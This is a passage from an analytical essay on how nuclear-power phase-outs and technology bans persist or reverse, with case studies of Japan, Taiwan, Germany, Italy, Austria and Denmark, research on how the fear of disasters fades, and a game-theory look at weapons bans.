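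The owners had good reason to keep their reactors in working order. World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* reports an estimate that restarting two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, would raise Tepco's earnings by 100 billion yen (US$633 million) a year. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) counts 32 Japanese reactors that could still operate as of March 2026: 15 operating, three with initial approval from the regulator, six under review and eight whose owners had not applied. Owners have permanently closed about 22 others. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026) later counted only 11 in operation, presumably because some of the restarted reactors were off for inspection.

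Restarts have been slow because a reactor needs both the regulator's permission and local consent. The law does not require a governor's consent, but by custom power companies wait for it. Tepco got permission for two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in December 2017, but the regulator barred it from using the plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures. The governor of Niigata Prefecture consented only in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him a month later. Tepco began starting up Unit 6 in January 2026, although EIA dates the restart to 9 February. The reactor had been off for almost 14 years and was the first of Tepco's to run since the accident.

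Chubu Electric falsified evidence in a safety review of its Hamaoka plant. It had shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request, because a very large earthquake is likely on that coast. When it later applied to restart two of the reactors, it had to show how violently an earthquake might shake them. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the company told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and picked the one closest to the average, but its staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

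The committee also found that senior managers had dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, and that staff had probably felt pressured because the restart was behind schedule. Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. But the outgoing president said the company would apply again, so Chubu still intended to reopen Hamaoka fifteen years after closing it.

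The Japanese government wants nuclear power to supply about 20% of electricity by the 2040 fiscal year. EIA estimates that this could take 30 reactors, nearly all of the 32 that can still operate. Tepco had already put off restarting Unit 7 until 2029 or 2030. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed its second restart because of a construction problem. Spent fuel may become a tighter limit. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive* (Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that the cooling pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full within five years. Even so, *Japani muutti mieltään* (Demokraatti, 2026) describes plans to replace or upgrade about five reactors in the 2040s and ten more in the 2050s.

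Japan's complete nuclear shutdown lasted less than two years, so by the simplest measure its phase-out effectively ended in 2015. But nuclear power supplied only 9% of Japan's electricity in 2024, less than a third of its earlier share. Accident damage, the cost of meeting the new rules and slow approvals have kept far more reactors shut than the short-lived plan to abandon nuclear power did.

### Taiwan: a change of policy ten months after closure

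Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party had promised to end nuclear power since it was founded in 1986. After winning power in 2016, it wrote a 2025 deadline into the Electricity Act and planned to close the island's six working reactors as their 40-year licences ran out. Voters abolished the deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but two months later the economics minister ruled out any extensions or restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*. The government could continue the phase-out without the deadline because the licences were still going to expire.

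In May 2025 Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties had a majority, changed the law again to let reactors run for 60 years. Days later, on 17 May, the licence of the last reactor, Maanshan 2, expired and it shut down. It had been supplying about 3% of Taiwan's electricity. A new licence would have required an application and a safety review, and there was no time for either. Two Belgian reactors closed in much the same way that year, after parliament had repealed that country's phase-out.

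The opposition then called a referendum on restarting Maanshan, which took place on 23 August 2025. About 74% of valid votes were in favour, but turnout was just under 30%. To pass, a proposal also needs yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, and this one fell about 660,000 short. President Lai Ching-te, of the DPP, accepted the result but said that a single referendum could not settle a scientific question about safety. He asked the state power company, Taipower, to start inspecting its older reactors once the rules were ready.

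On 21 March 2026, ten months after the closure, Lai announced that the government and Taipower had begun a process that could reopen Maanshan and a second plant, in New Taipei. Chao's *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited* lists Lai's reasons as growing demand for electricity from AI, the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports, and geopolitical risk. Lai also said that Taiwan had achieved its nuclear-free goal in 2025 and now faced new challenges. An environmental group compared him to a smoker who declares he has quit after a day without a cigarette, then starts again the next day. Few in his party objected. The closure may have made the reversal easier for them, because they could say they had kept their promise.

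Taiwan had also failed to build enough to replace nuclear power. Renewables supplied about 13% of its electricity in 2025, against a target of 20%, and imports provided nearly all its energy. The Taiwan Climate Action Network still prefers renewables to restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant. Its research director calculates that meeting the government's 2030 target would raise annual renewable output from 37.8 to 100 billion kilowatt-hours, whereas Maanshan would add only about 15 billion, and he doubts the plant could restart by then. His comparison of what each could supply is fair, but it assumes the government will meet its target, and it missed the last one by about a third.

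Taipower applied to reopen the plant the same month. According to World Nuclear News' *Taipower applies to restart Maanshan plant*, once the regulator approved its plan, the company would still need 18 to 24 months for safety inspections, followed by a further review and a new licence. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reported in September that the regulator had finished examining the plan. The economics minister has said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest.

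By then the main argument was over how quickly to restart the plants and who was to blame for the phase-out. Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) records that the largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, wanted Lai to apologise for phasing out nuclear power. Liu's *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (2026) describes business groups pressing for a faster restart as gas prices rose. On 28 November people voted on whether to use nuclear power and abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. Preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) show about 62% in favour. This time the yes votes came to 37% of the electorate, well above the threshold.

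The vote neither authorises a restart nor repeals the remaining phase-out provisions. The Basic Environment Act of 2002 still obliges the government to plan for a nuclear-free country, so the phase-out remains partly in force in law, though President Lai has abandoned it and most voters have rejected it. If Maanshan reopens in 2028, Taiwan will have gone about three years without nuclear power, roughly two of them because of inspections and licensing. Lai's plan leaves out the two oldest reactors, at Chinshan, whose licences expired in 2018 and 2019.

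### Germany: what "irreversible" means

Germany reversed its nuclear policy twice before it closed most of its reactors. The Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a gradual exit in 2000, and a law of 2002 limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In 2010 a government under Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, extended the reactors' lives. She reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident a few months later. As World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* recounts, a law of August 2011 closed eight reactors immediately, and the government set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Three of them stayed open until April 2023 because of the energy crisis.

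Germany's 2002 policy lasted eight years and its 2010 policy less than one, but its 2011 policy has lasted fifteen. The plant closures explain only part of this, because some reactors kept running for the first twelve of those years. Broad agreement on leaving nuclear power probably mattered more at first. The governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens all voted for the 2011 law, and the Left voted against it because it wanted a quicker and firmer exit.

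In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also a Christian Democrat, said that he regretted the exit but that it could not be reversed (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026). His remarks came after the president of the European Commission had called the move away from nuclear power a strategic mistake. An exit can be irreversible because engineers cannot restart the plants, because a restart would cost too much, because no company trusts the government enough to pay for one, or because parliament will not allow it. Merz did not have to say which reason applied, but they would keep the reactors closed for very different lengths of time.

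Restarting Germany's recently closed reactors would be technically difficult but is not yet impossible. In June 2026 a group of experts, including former managers of the Emsland, Biblis, Philippsburg and Brokdorf plants, wrote to the German government that the reactors could run again. They pointed out that plants of German or similar design still operate in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Brazil, so the industry retains the practical know-how. They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, which concludes that up to 14 reactors could return to service.

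The figure of 14 reactors looks optimistic. Only nine German reactors have closed since the law of August 2011, so the other five must have been out of service for about fifteen years. The former managers know the plants well, but they and Nuklearia are campaigning for a restart. Even their case depends on stopping demolition soon. The report assumes that demolition will stop and preparations will begin in January 2027, and it warns that dismantling does further damage. Workers were already taking Emsland apart when Serrao visited in the spring of 2026 (*Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, 2026). After enough dismantling, a "restart" would mean building a new reactor inside an old building and would save little except the site.

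Cost is harder to judge because nobody knows how much equipment each plant would need. The Radiant report claims that electricity from restarted reactors would be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies if politicians removed the obstacles. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a comment on the German site news.de, accepts that much is technically possible but argues that a comeback taking four years would cost more than it brought in. The environment minister, Carsten Schneider, a Social Democrat, objects to paying for a technology that still needs state support after 75 years. His objection is stronger against new reactors than against old ones, whose owners have already spent most of the money. The value left in that investment depends on what the demolition crews have removed.

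The former managers concede in their letter that the power companies "have no interest in resuming reactor operation" under present rules. They blame the legal separation of power stations from grids, and think other investors would come forward if the nuclear law changed. Katherina Reiche, who worked in the energy industry before becoming economy minister in 2025, gave a different reason when she took office. She says in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear* that companies would need to trust a pro-nuclear decision to outlast one parliament, and that the industry doubts any such decision would be permanent. That doubt is reasonable, because companies planned for longer reactor lives after the 2010 decision and lost them within months. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation for the accelerated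 exit.

Coalition politics is the most immediate obstacle to Germany's return to nuclear power, but it may also be the shortest-lived, since a different parliament could produce a majority within a few years. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies favour nuclear power but hold only 208 of the 630 seats. Their partners, the Social Democrats, oppose a return, so a majority would require votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which Merz refuses to work. The AfD proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. The agency also reported that veterans of the anti-nuclear movement were determined not to go back.

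Merz is therefore right that his government can't realistically restart these reactors, but wrong if he means that Germany could never run them again. The political obstacle is temporary and could end after the next federal election, due in 2029. If demolition continues until then, a new majority would find less left to restart, and companies would be even less interested. Demolition could eventually make a restart physically impossible.

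Closing the plants also seems to have changed what pro-nuclear politicians think is worth attempting. Reiche said Germany could have kept the last three reactors running for much longer during the energy crisis but missed the opportunity. Even a government that included the Greens postponed their closure by a few months, yet a chancellor who regrets the exit has not tried to reverse it since they shut. His coalition is part of the reason, but Reiche's doubts about investors would remain even if he governed with other parties.

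Germany is still debating nuclear power. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported in November that an expert council at the think tank R21 wanted nuclear power to play a larger role. That same month, Reiche planned to bring coal and oil plants back from the reserve temporarily, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). Germany had kept those plants available for an emergency, but it had no reactors in reserve. Support for Germany's approach is also weakening abroad. In Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), a Spanish industry representative recalls that Spain was following Germany's example in 2024, but conservative parties that support nuclear power won the Spanish election in November 2026.

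### Italy: two reversals and no reactor

Italy opened four nuclear plants from the early 1960s onwards. In a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, about 80% of voters chose repeal (Vinciguerra 2026, *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum che bandì*). The provisions in question included the state's power to impose a plant on an unwilling municipality and payments to municipalities that accepted one. The referendum did not propose a ban, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last two plants closed in 1990.

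In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back to Italy, but it had not started building a reactor when the Fukushima accident happened. It then suspended its plans for at least a year. In June 2011, as World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) recounts, 94% of voters rejected new reactors. These voters only had to reject a plan. If Italy had still had plants it could restart, some might already have been running by then, and closing them would have meant giving up the electricity they supplied.

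The Senate gave final approval to another law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and the choice of sites, but does not itself authorise any reactor. Il Post's *Il parlamento ha approvato una legge delega sul nucleare per installare reattori* (2026) says the law excludes large conventional plants and permits only small modular reactors. Pagella Politica's more detailed *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) says the decrees will settle which types to allow. The second account is more likely to be right, though the government clearly prefers small reactors and presents them as a break with the technology that voters rejected.

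The environment minister hopes for the first plants in 2033 or 2034, and a group led by the French company EDF is aiming for 2035. Both dates look ambitious. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a single 300-megawatt reactor, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. Michele Governatori, of the climate think tank ECCO, welcomes the new rules but expects they will show how few private investors are interested. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, because none of the places judged suitable has agreed to take it. Finding a town that wants a reactor will be hard too, though it may be easier than finding one for the waste because reactors bring more jobs.

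A further referendum could stop the programme. Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026) names referendums as the unknown facing the new law, and environmental groups and opposition parties already oppose it. Italy stopped producing nuclear power but still buys a great deal of electricity from reactors in neighbouring countries. These imports have made the exit easier to keep to and given Italians less reason than most to regret it.

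### How closure adds time

| Country | Working reactors before the exit | No reactor running | National policy turned back towards nuclear power | Reactors running again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 54 | September 2013 to August 2015 | December 2012 | From August 2015 |
| Taiwan | 6 | Since May 2025 | March 2026 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Germany | 17 | Since April 2023 | Not since 2011 | No plan |
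| Italy | 4 | Since 1990 | 2009, until 2011; again in 2026 | 2033 to 2035, by official and industry forecasts |

The countries with fewer plants left that they could restart have gone longer without nuclear power, or expect to. Four cases cannot prove that demolition is the cause, especially since two of the exits are only a few years old. A country determined to give up nuclear power is also more likely to dismantle its plants, so demolition may partly be a sign of commitment. Italy also had far fewer reactors to replace than Japan.

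Italy gives the clearest evidence that a country can remain without working reactors even after it drops its policy against them. Its renunciation was in force from 1987 to 2009 and again from 2011 to 2026, about 37 years in all, and the government reversed it twice. That is a reversal rate of roughly 5% a year, which would give the policy a half-life of only 13 years, though two events are far too few to establish a reliable rate. Yet Italy has had no working reactor for 36 years. The first reversal did not last long enough for anyone to build one.

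A phase-out is better protected when returning to nuclear power takes a long time, because the new policy can be overturned just as the old one was. Suppose, as in the Swedish example, that each new parliament has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's policy. If a company needs ten years to build a reactor and thirty to recover its money, the policy must survive about ten elections, and the chance of that is 35%. If the company can instead restart a reactor in two years and recover the cost in ten, the policy must survive only three elections, and the chance rises to 73%. Governments can improve these odds by promising compensation, as Sweden proposes to do, but then taxpayers bear the risk.

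Local opposition works in a similar way. Japanese governors could delay the restart of existing reactors, and an Italian town could refuse a new one before construction starts. Each year of delay also leaves time for another accident like the one that ended Italy's first attempt to return to nuclear power.

Destroying a technology does less to prevent a country from returning to it when the technology survives elsewhere. The Ming court had no foreign fleet to buy, but Italy can order reactors from France, and German engineers can learn from plants still running in Switzerland and Brazil. If every country had given up nuclear power at once, much more of the knowledge and industry needed to return to it would have been lost. As it is, a country that dismantles its reactors can still go back to nuclear power if it can find the money and a community willing to host a plant, and keep its policy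 in place long enough to finish the work.

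## How fear of a disaster fades or becomes custom

Closing reactors slows a return to nuclear power, but people may still want one. Whether they do depends partly on how much they still fear an accident, and that fear tends to weaken. People who lived through an accident die or move away, years without harm make another seem less likely, and a newer danger, such as a gas shortage, may begin to look worse. A ban based on fear alone would probably be at risk of repeal within a few decades. Austria's ban has instead become a custom, which most Austrians keep without much thought.

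### Opinion before and after an accident

The most useful surveys repeat a question before and after an accident, or go back to the same people, because people are bad at judging how much their own views have changed. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) followed a group of Dutch citizens from two months before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until the end of 1987. The change they reported in their attitudes was only weakly related to the change in their answers.

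Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, compares national polls from before and after the accident.

| Country | Opinion | Before | Soon after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | For the national nuclear programme | 52% (1982) | 29% |
| West Germany | Against it | 46% (1982) | 69% |
| Britain | For more nuclear power | 34% (March 1986) | 18% (May 1986) |
| Britain | For building no more plants, or closing them | 53% (March 1986) | 75% (May 1986) |
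| United States | Against nuclear power | about 44% | 49% |
| United States | Against a plant in the neighbourhood | 60% (1979) | 70% (May 1986) |

The British polls are the best guide to the effect of Chernobyl, since they were only two months apart. Some of the West German fall may have come before the accident, between 1982 and 1986. A year after Chernobyl, West German support had risen by nearly 10 points, less than half of what it had lost. Opinion had recovered much faster after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Within a year, support in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia was back at its old level or higher. Renn attributes the rise in West Germany to that year's crisis in Iran, which threatened oil supplies.

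Renn thought countries reacted differently because of how much fallout they received and how many of their people had already made up their minds. Supporters of nuclear power can usually explain an accident away, but undecided people may use it to choose a side. Spain and Italy had many undecided people in 1979 and stayed more sceptical for years. Greece also had many undecided people, and opinion there changed dramatically after Chernobyl even though the country received relatively little fallout. Renn expected Chernobyl's long-term effect in Britain to be weak, but he was probably wrong. In PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect*, Dr Poortinga, who later surveyed people in Britain and Japan, recalls that Chernobyl "led to long term opposition".

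Fear does not fade steadily either. The Dutch citizens were more hostile to nuclear power a month after Chernobyl, less so five months later, and more hostile than ever by the end of 1987. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant rose throughout, even though a year and a half passed without another accident. *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, which surveyed 286 people five times between December 1986 and October 1988, found that individuals changed their minds far more than the average suggested. Supporters of nuclear power were less consistent than opponents and had more mixed feelings about it.

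Swiss researchers surveyed the same people before and after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, questioned 463 people in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011, and found that the accident had reduced their acceptance of nuclear power. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people five months before the accident and directly after it, and found that trust strongly affected the risks and benefits they saw in nuclear power.

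Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 people about 15 months before Fukushima and 20 months after it. Some supporters had turned against nuclear power or become undecided, mainly because their view of its benefits had changed, rather than their view of its risks. The Dutch citizens had also come to doubt the benefits, though only gradually. This makes opposition more fragile than it looks, because people who oppose nuclear power as unnecessary may change their minds when electricity becomes expensive, even if they fear an accident as much as before.

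The effect of Fukushima also varied between countries. Poortinga suggests that British acceptance may have held up because people blamed the accident on an earthquake and tsunami, which they did not expect at home. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports a follow-up study in one area three years after the accident. Acceptance had largely recovered among the people whose acceptance had fallen most, but residents were more opposed to a plant in their own city than before Fukushima, and much less tolerant of nuclear incidents, whether serious or not. Researchers still disagree about what explains the national differences. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which used a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, argues that earlier work had misunderstood the role of national circumstances.

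By March 2025 most Germans wanted nuclear power back. *German poll* (Shelton, 2025) reports an Innofact survey of 1,007 people aged 18 to 79, in which 55% favoured a return and 36% opposed it. Support was above 60% among men but below 50% among women, and it was higher in the south and east than in the north and west. Supporters disagreed about what a return should involve, with about 32% of all respondents wanting new reactors and 22% wanting only to restart the most recently closed ones.

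Germans changed their minds about nuclear power within living memory of the accidents. Everybody in the survey was alive during Fukushima, and anyone over 50 was old enough to remember Chernobyl. New worries and new signals from politicians probably mattered more than the loss of witnesses. Meyer and Schoen (2015) found that German voters grew more sceptical of nuclear power after Fukushima, especially supporters of the governing parties, whose leaders had just turned against it. By 2025 Germans had experienced a different danger in the gas crisis, and the Christian Democrats were looking into restarting reactors. We can't determine from a single poll how much each of these contributed.

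### Building beside the river again

We need a much longer record to see what happens once the witnesses have died. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, found one in the villages and towns of what is now the Czech Republic. They studied seven exceptional floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. Using written and archaeological records, they identified 1,293 settlements founded in the 25 years before each flood or the 50 years after it, and measured how high the centre of each settlement stood above the nearest watercourse.

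In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded their settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years they built about as low as they had before the flood, and the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and his colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. The witnesses' descendants hear about it only by word of mouth, which carries less emotion, and they may find the old people's warnings ridiculous. These floods came 61 to 224 years apart, so hardly anyone who had seen one was left to warn of the next.

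People may have remembered the danger and accepted it, rather than forgotten it, because they needed water every day and met a great flood only once in several generations. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a growing population was running short of safe land by the eighteenth century. Two of their results fit their explanation poorly. New settlements moved uphill by more in the rest of the country, which was meant to serve as a comparison, than they did near the Vltava. The researchers reply that many of the floods struck there too. And among 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share founded inside those zones did not differ significantly before and after the floods.

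The timing also doesn't fit the death of witnesses very closely. A person aged 20 at the time of a flood would have been 45 when the second generation began, so caution declined while many witnesses were probably still alive. Their say over where to build may have ended some years before they died. The researchers counted in blocks of 25 years, so their results cannot show exactly when people returned to the river.

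The study is still good evidence that memory alone does little to stop people from settling where floods reach. Each group of founders chose its site afresh, usually with no rule against building by the river and no reliable record of how far the water had reached. Systematic flood records mostly began in the twentieth century. A ban on a technology has an advantage over the memory of a flood because it stays in force after people have forgotten the reason for it, unless somebody takes the trouble to change it.

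### Austria: from a close vote to a national position

Austria's opposition to nuclear power did not begin with an accident. The country had built a plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, with the support of both main parties, the unions and the employers. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant in the early 1970s, and most of the others were indifferent. Local protests then grew into a national movement. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, from the House of Austrian History, mentions an early march by eight people.

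The movement succeeded because it divided the parties. The conservative People's Party, then in opposition, withdrew its support for the plant. The party had seen the Swedish Centre Party come to power in 1976 on an anti-nuclear promise and hoped to do the same. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, did not want his party to take sole responsibility for opening the plant, so he called a referendum.

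On 5 November 1978, almost five months before Three Mile Island, 50.5% voted against opening Zwentendorf. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and polls had predicted a clear win for opening the plant. Many Austrians remember the result as a verdict on Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Bayer thinks it mattered more that the People's Party did not ask its voters to support the plant, since many people in its strongholds stayed home.

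Parliament unanimously passed a law against nuclear power that December, which kept the subject out of the 1979 election. The protest movement more or less disappeared after winning the referendum, but the owners kept the plant mothballed. In 1980 a union-led petition for nuclear power drew more signatures than a rival petition against it, and by the early 1980s polls showed a clear swing in favour of opening the plant. In March 1985 Franz Köck, a Social Democrat who worked for the Danube hydropower company, told parliament that more than 350 nuclear plants were running around the world and that nothing catastrophic had happened at any of them.

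That month Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried to call a second referendum. His party had said that calling one would need a two-thirds majority in parliament, because it wanted the People's Party to share responsibility. The motion won by 91 votes to 90, far short of two-thirds. If a simple majority had been enough, Austria would have held the referendum, and the polls suggest that voters would have approved Zwentendorf. The plant might then have been about to open, or already running, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded 13 months after the vote in parliament.

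Chernobyl ended the argument within days. In early May 1986 Sinowatz himself, the mayor of Vienna and both candidates for president all declared that Zwentendorf was finished. Austria was among the western countries most affected by the fallout, and the authorities told people to keep children indoors when it rained, restricted the grazing of dairy cows and delayed the hunting season. Fear explains why politicians changed their minds so quickly, but not why no later government has tried again, as governments in Sweden and Italy did.

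Party competition is a better explanation. After the failure of 1985, neither main party could gain anything from Zwentendorf. After Chernobyl, both could treat the embarrassment of an unused power station as proof of Austria's good judgement. Bayer adds that many Austrians were glad of something to be proud of, since the controversy over the wartime past of the presidential candidate Kurt Waldheim had hurt the country's image. Müller's *Austria* describes how the parties then began to compete over which of them was best at fighting nuclear power in other countries, especially at plants near the border. A party that proposed a reactor at home would have given its rivals an easy issue to use against it.

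Bayer concludes that the political parties built the consensus from the top down and that the protest movement gets too much credit. He is right about the years after 1978, when the movement had little influence and opinion swung back towards nuclear power. But he may underrate the movement's earlier role. Without the protests, there would probably have been no referendum, and Zwentendorf would have opened.

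Rejecting nuclear power has since become part of what it means to be Austrian. In his master's thesis, Bayer describes how Austrians restate this position at every opportunity, such as after the Fukushima accident, and how they later took a similar stand against genetically modified crops. *Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria* argues that in the process they forgot how enthusiastic the country had been about nuclear power until the 1970s. In *Investigating Austrian nuclear nationalism*, from the University of Vienna, a scholar who grew up in Austria recalls rejecting nuclear power for most of his life "without a special interest in the issue". He had no accident in mind and had never weighed the drawbacks, but took it as obvious that the technology was no solution. He is only one person, but his attitude is what we would expect of a custom.

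Austria's custom was also easy to keep. The electricity industry had been hesitant about nuclear power from the start because it could still expand hydropower cheaply. Hydropower can't be the whole explanation, since Austria also had it in 1985, when the government wanted to open the Zwentendorf plant, and Sweden had plenty of it but kept its reactors. But Sweden would have had to replace the electricity its reactors supplied, whereas Zwentendorf had never supplied any. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) reports that the site now generates solar power and that people hire it for films and fashion shows.

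### Denmark: a ban without a cause

Denmark decided against nuclear power in 1985, also before Chernobyl. Its ban has lasted more than 40 years but has not become as great a source of national pride as Austria's. When the Danish parliament voted in 2025 to study nuclear power, it treated it mainly as a question of energy supply.

According to World Nuclear News' *Denmark begins study on potential use of nuclear energy*, officials were to examine whether small modular reactors would make economic sense in Denmark, and what laws, regulators and staff the country would need if it lifted the ban. The energy minister, Lars Aagaard, said he had an open mind, but that debating the ban without considering everything else involved "sends a signal without substance". Business groups and universities had already formed an alliance to campaign for repeal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Denmark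 launches SMR study* reports that about 55% of Danes now view nuclear power favourably.

Cost is now the strongest argument for keeping Denmark's ban on nuclear power. Wind supplied 58% of the country's electricity in 2024 and solar 11%, according to SpaceWar. B.T.'s *Vismænd* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Denmark's official economic advisers did not think conventional nuclear plants could compete. The advisers cited estimates that nuclear power in the European Union costs $170 per megawatt-hour, even allowing for its benefits to the grid, and would still cost $130 in 2050. Solar and wind power cost at most $85. The advisers still saw a case for letting private companies build reactors without subsidies, if the state first set safety rules and had an authority to enforce them. On that view the ban is hardly necessary, because reactors could not compete anyway.

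Such a ban could be vulnerable if reactors became cheaper. Ea Energianalyse's *Analysis of Nuclear Power in Denmark* finds that manufacturers could begin producing the most mature small reactors in series between 2030 and 2035, if demonstration projects succeed.

Some fear remains, at least of reactors nearby. In June 2026 a company applied for Swedish state aid to build two large reactors at Barsebäck, the closed Swedish plant near Copenhagen. *Poll shows many Danes worried about planned nuclear reactors at Barsebäck* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that 39.5% of about 1,000 Danes were worried by the plan and over 38% thought the reactors should not be built. The site's owner says it will not provide the land. As in the Chinese survey, people can approve of nuclear power in general and still object to a plant near their city.

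### What can replace fear

In 1985, when fear had faded and rejecting nuclear power had not yet become a custom, only the two-thirds requirement stopped Austria from holding a second referendum on its ban. Sweden, by contrast, repealed its phase-out by a margin of two votes. A demanding procedure can keep a ban in place while support for it is low, but it cannot hold off a large and lasting majority. Austria's ban then gained new support, but only because the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, before the ban could be overturned.

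A ban is also easier to keep when a country can easily do without the technology, but that does not turn the ban into a custom. Denmark could do without nuclear power at least as easily as Austria, yet most members of its parliament were willing to reconsider. Austria seems to differ because its politicians kept finding reasons to defend the ban in public, and could win votes by doing so. Fanta and colleagues think that a community forgets a danger unless something reminds it about once in a generation. Austrians have been reminded much more often, by events such as disputes over plants near the border in the 1990s, Fukushima, and a 2015 campaign against Hinkley Point C, a planned British plant. The foreign plant nearest Denmark closed in 2005, which may be one reason the subject became less contentious there.

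Austria's custom therefore depends partly on other countries' reactors. If every country gave up nuclear power, Austrian parties would have no foreign plants to campaign against, and no new accident would remind voters of the danger. The ban would then rest on law and habit alone, and no one yet knows whether those would be enough. It also hasn't yet had to last without people who remember Chernobyl, since Austrians who were 20 at the time are only about 60 now.

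## Weapons bans under military threat

Austria could keep its ban on nuclear power whatever its neighbours did, and the Tokugawa shoguns could let their guns fall out of date because no foreign rival was ready to attack. States that give up a weapon rarely have that freedom. A state may prefer that nobody had the weapon and still fear being the only one without it. Governments have tried to overcome that fear with treaties against poison gas, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, with very different results.

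### Why both sides might hold back

Suppose two states are at war, and each must decide whether to use a banned weapon. The table gives invented scores for how one state fares, and the other state's scores mirror these.

| | Enemy abstains | Enemy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Use it | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores higher by using the weapon, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other uses it. So both use it and score 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

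The ability to retaliate changes the scores, because a war lasts longer than one attack. If the victim can retaliate with the same weapon, the attacker has the advantage only during a head start, a fraction f of the war, and afterwards both sides use the weapon. Attacking an enemy who had abstained then scores 4f + (1 − f), or 1 + 3f, and abstaining until the enemy attacks scores 1 − f. If p is the chance that the enemy will abstain, a state does better to abstain when p is greater than f/(2(1 − f)). With a head start of a tenth of the war, that chance must be at least about 6%, and with a head start of half the war, it must be more than 50%. If the head start is longer than two-thirds of the war, the state does better to attack even if the enemy is certain to abstain. This is the case against a victim who can never retaliate, because the head start then lasts for the whole war.

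Inspection helps mainly by shortening the head start that a state gets from arming in secret. Its enemy may have no masks, medicines or weapons of its own, but will have time to prepare if inspectors find the arsenal early. Inspection also lets an honest state show that it has nothing to hide, which raises p.

A state that uses the weapon faces shame at home and among its allies. In the table, using the weapon always gains one point, so shame that counted as a loss of more than one point would restrain both sides even if neither could retaliate. But a state that expects to be conquered has far more than one point to gain from using the weapon, and there is no reason to expect the shame to grow in proportion.

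### Poison gas between enemies who could reply

The first modern ban on gas lasted less than sixteen years. In 1899, before any army had a useful gas shell, a conference at The Hague prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and the British and French soon used gas too. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured more than a million. Those deaths were only around 1% of the military total, so they cannot fully explain the revulsion that followed. Gas also choked and blinded men who could not see it coming, and civilians expected gas attacks on their cities in the next war.

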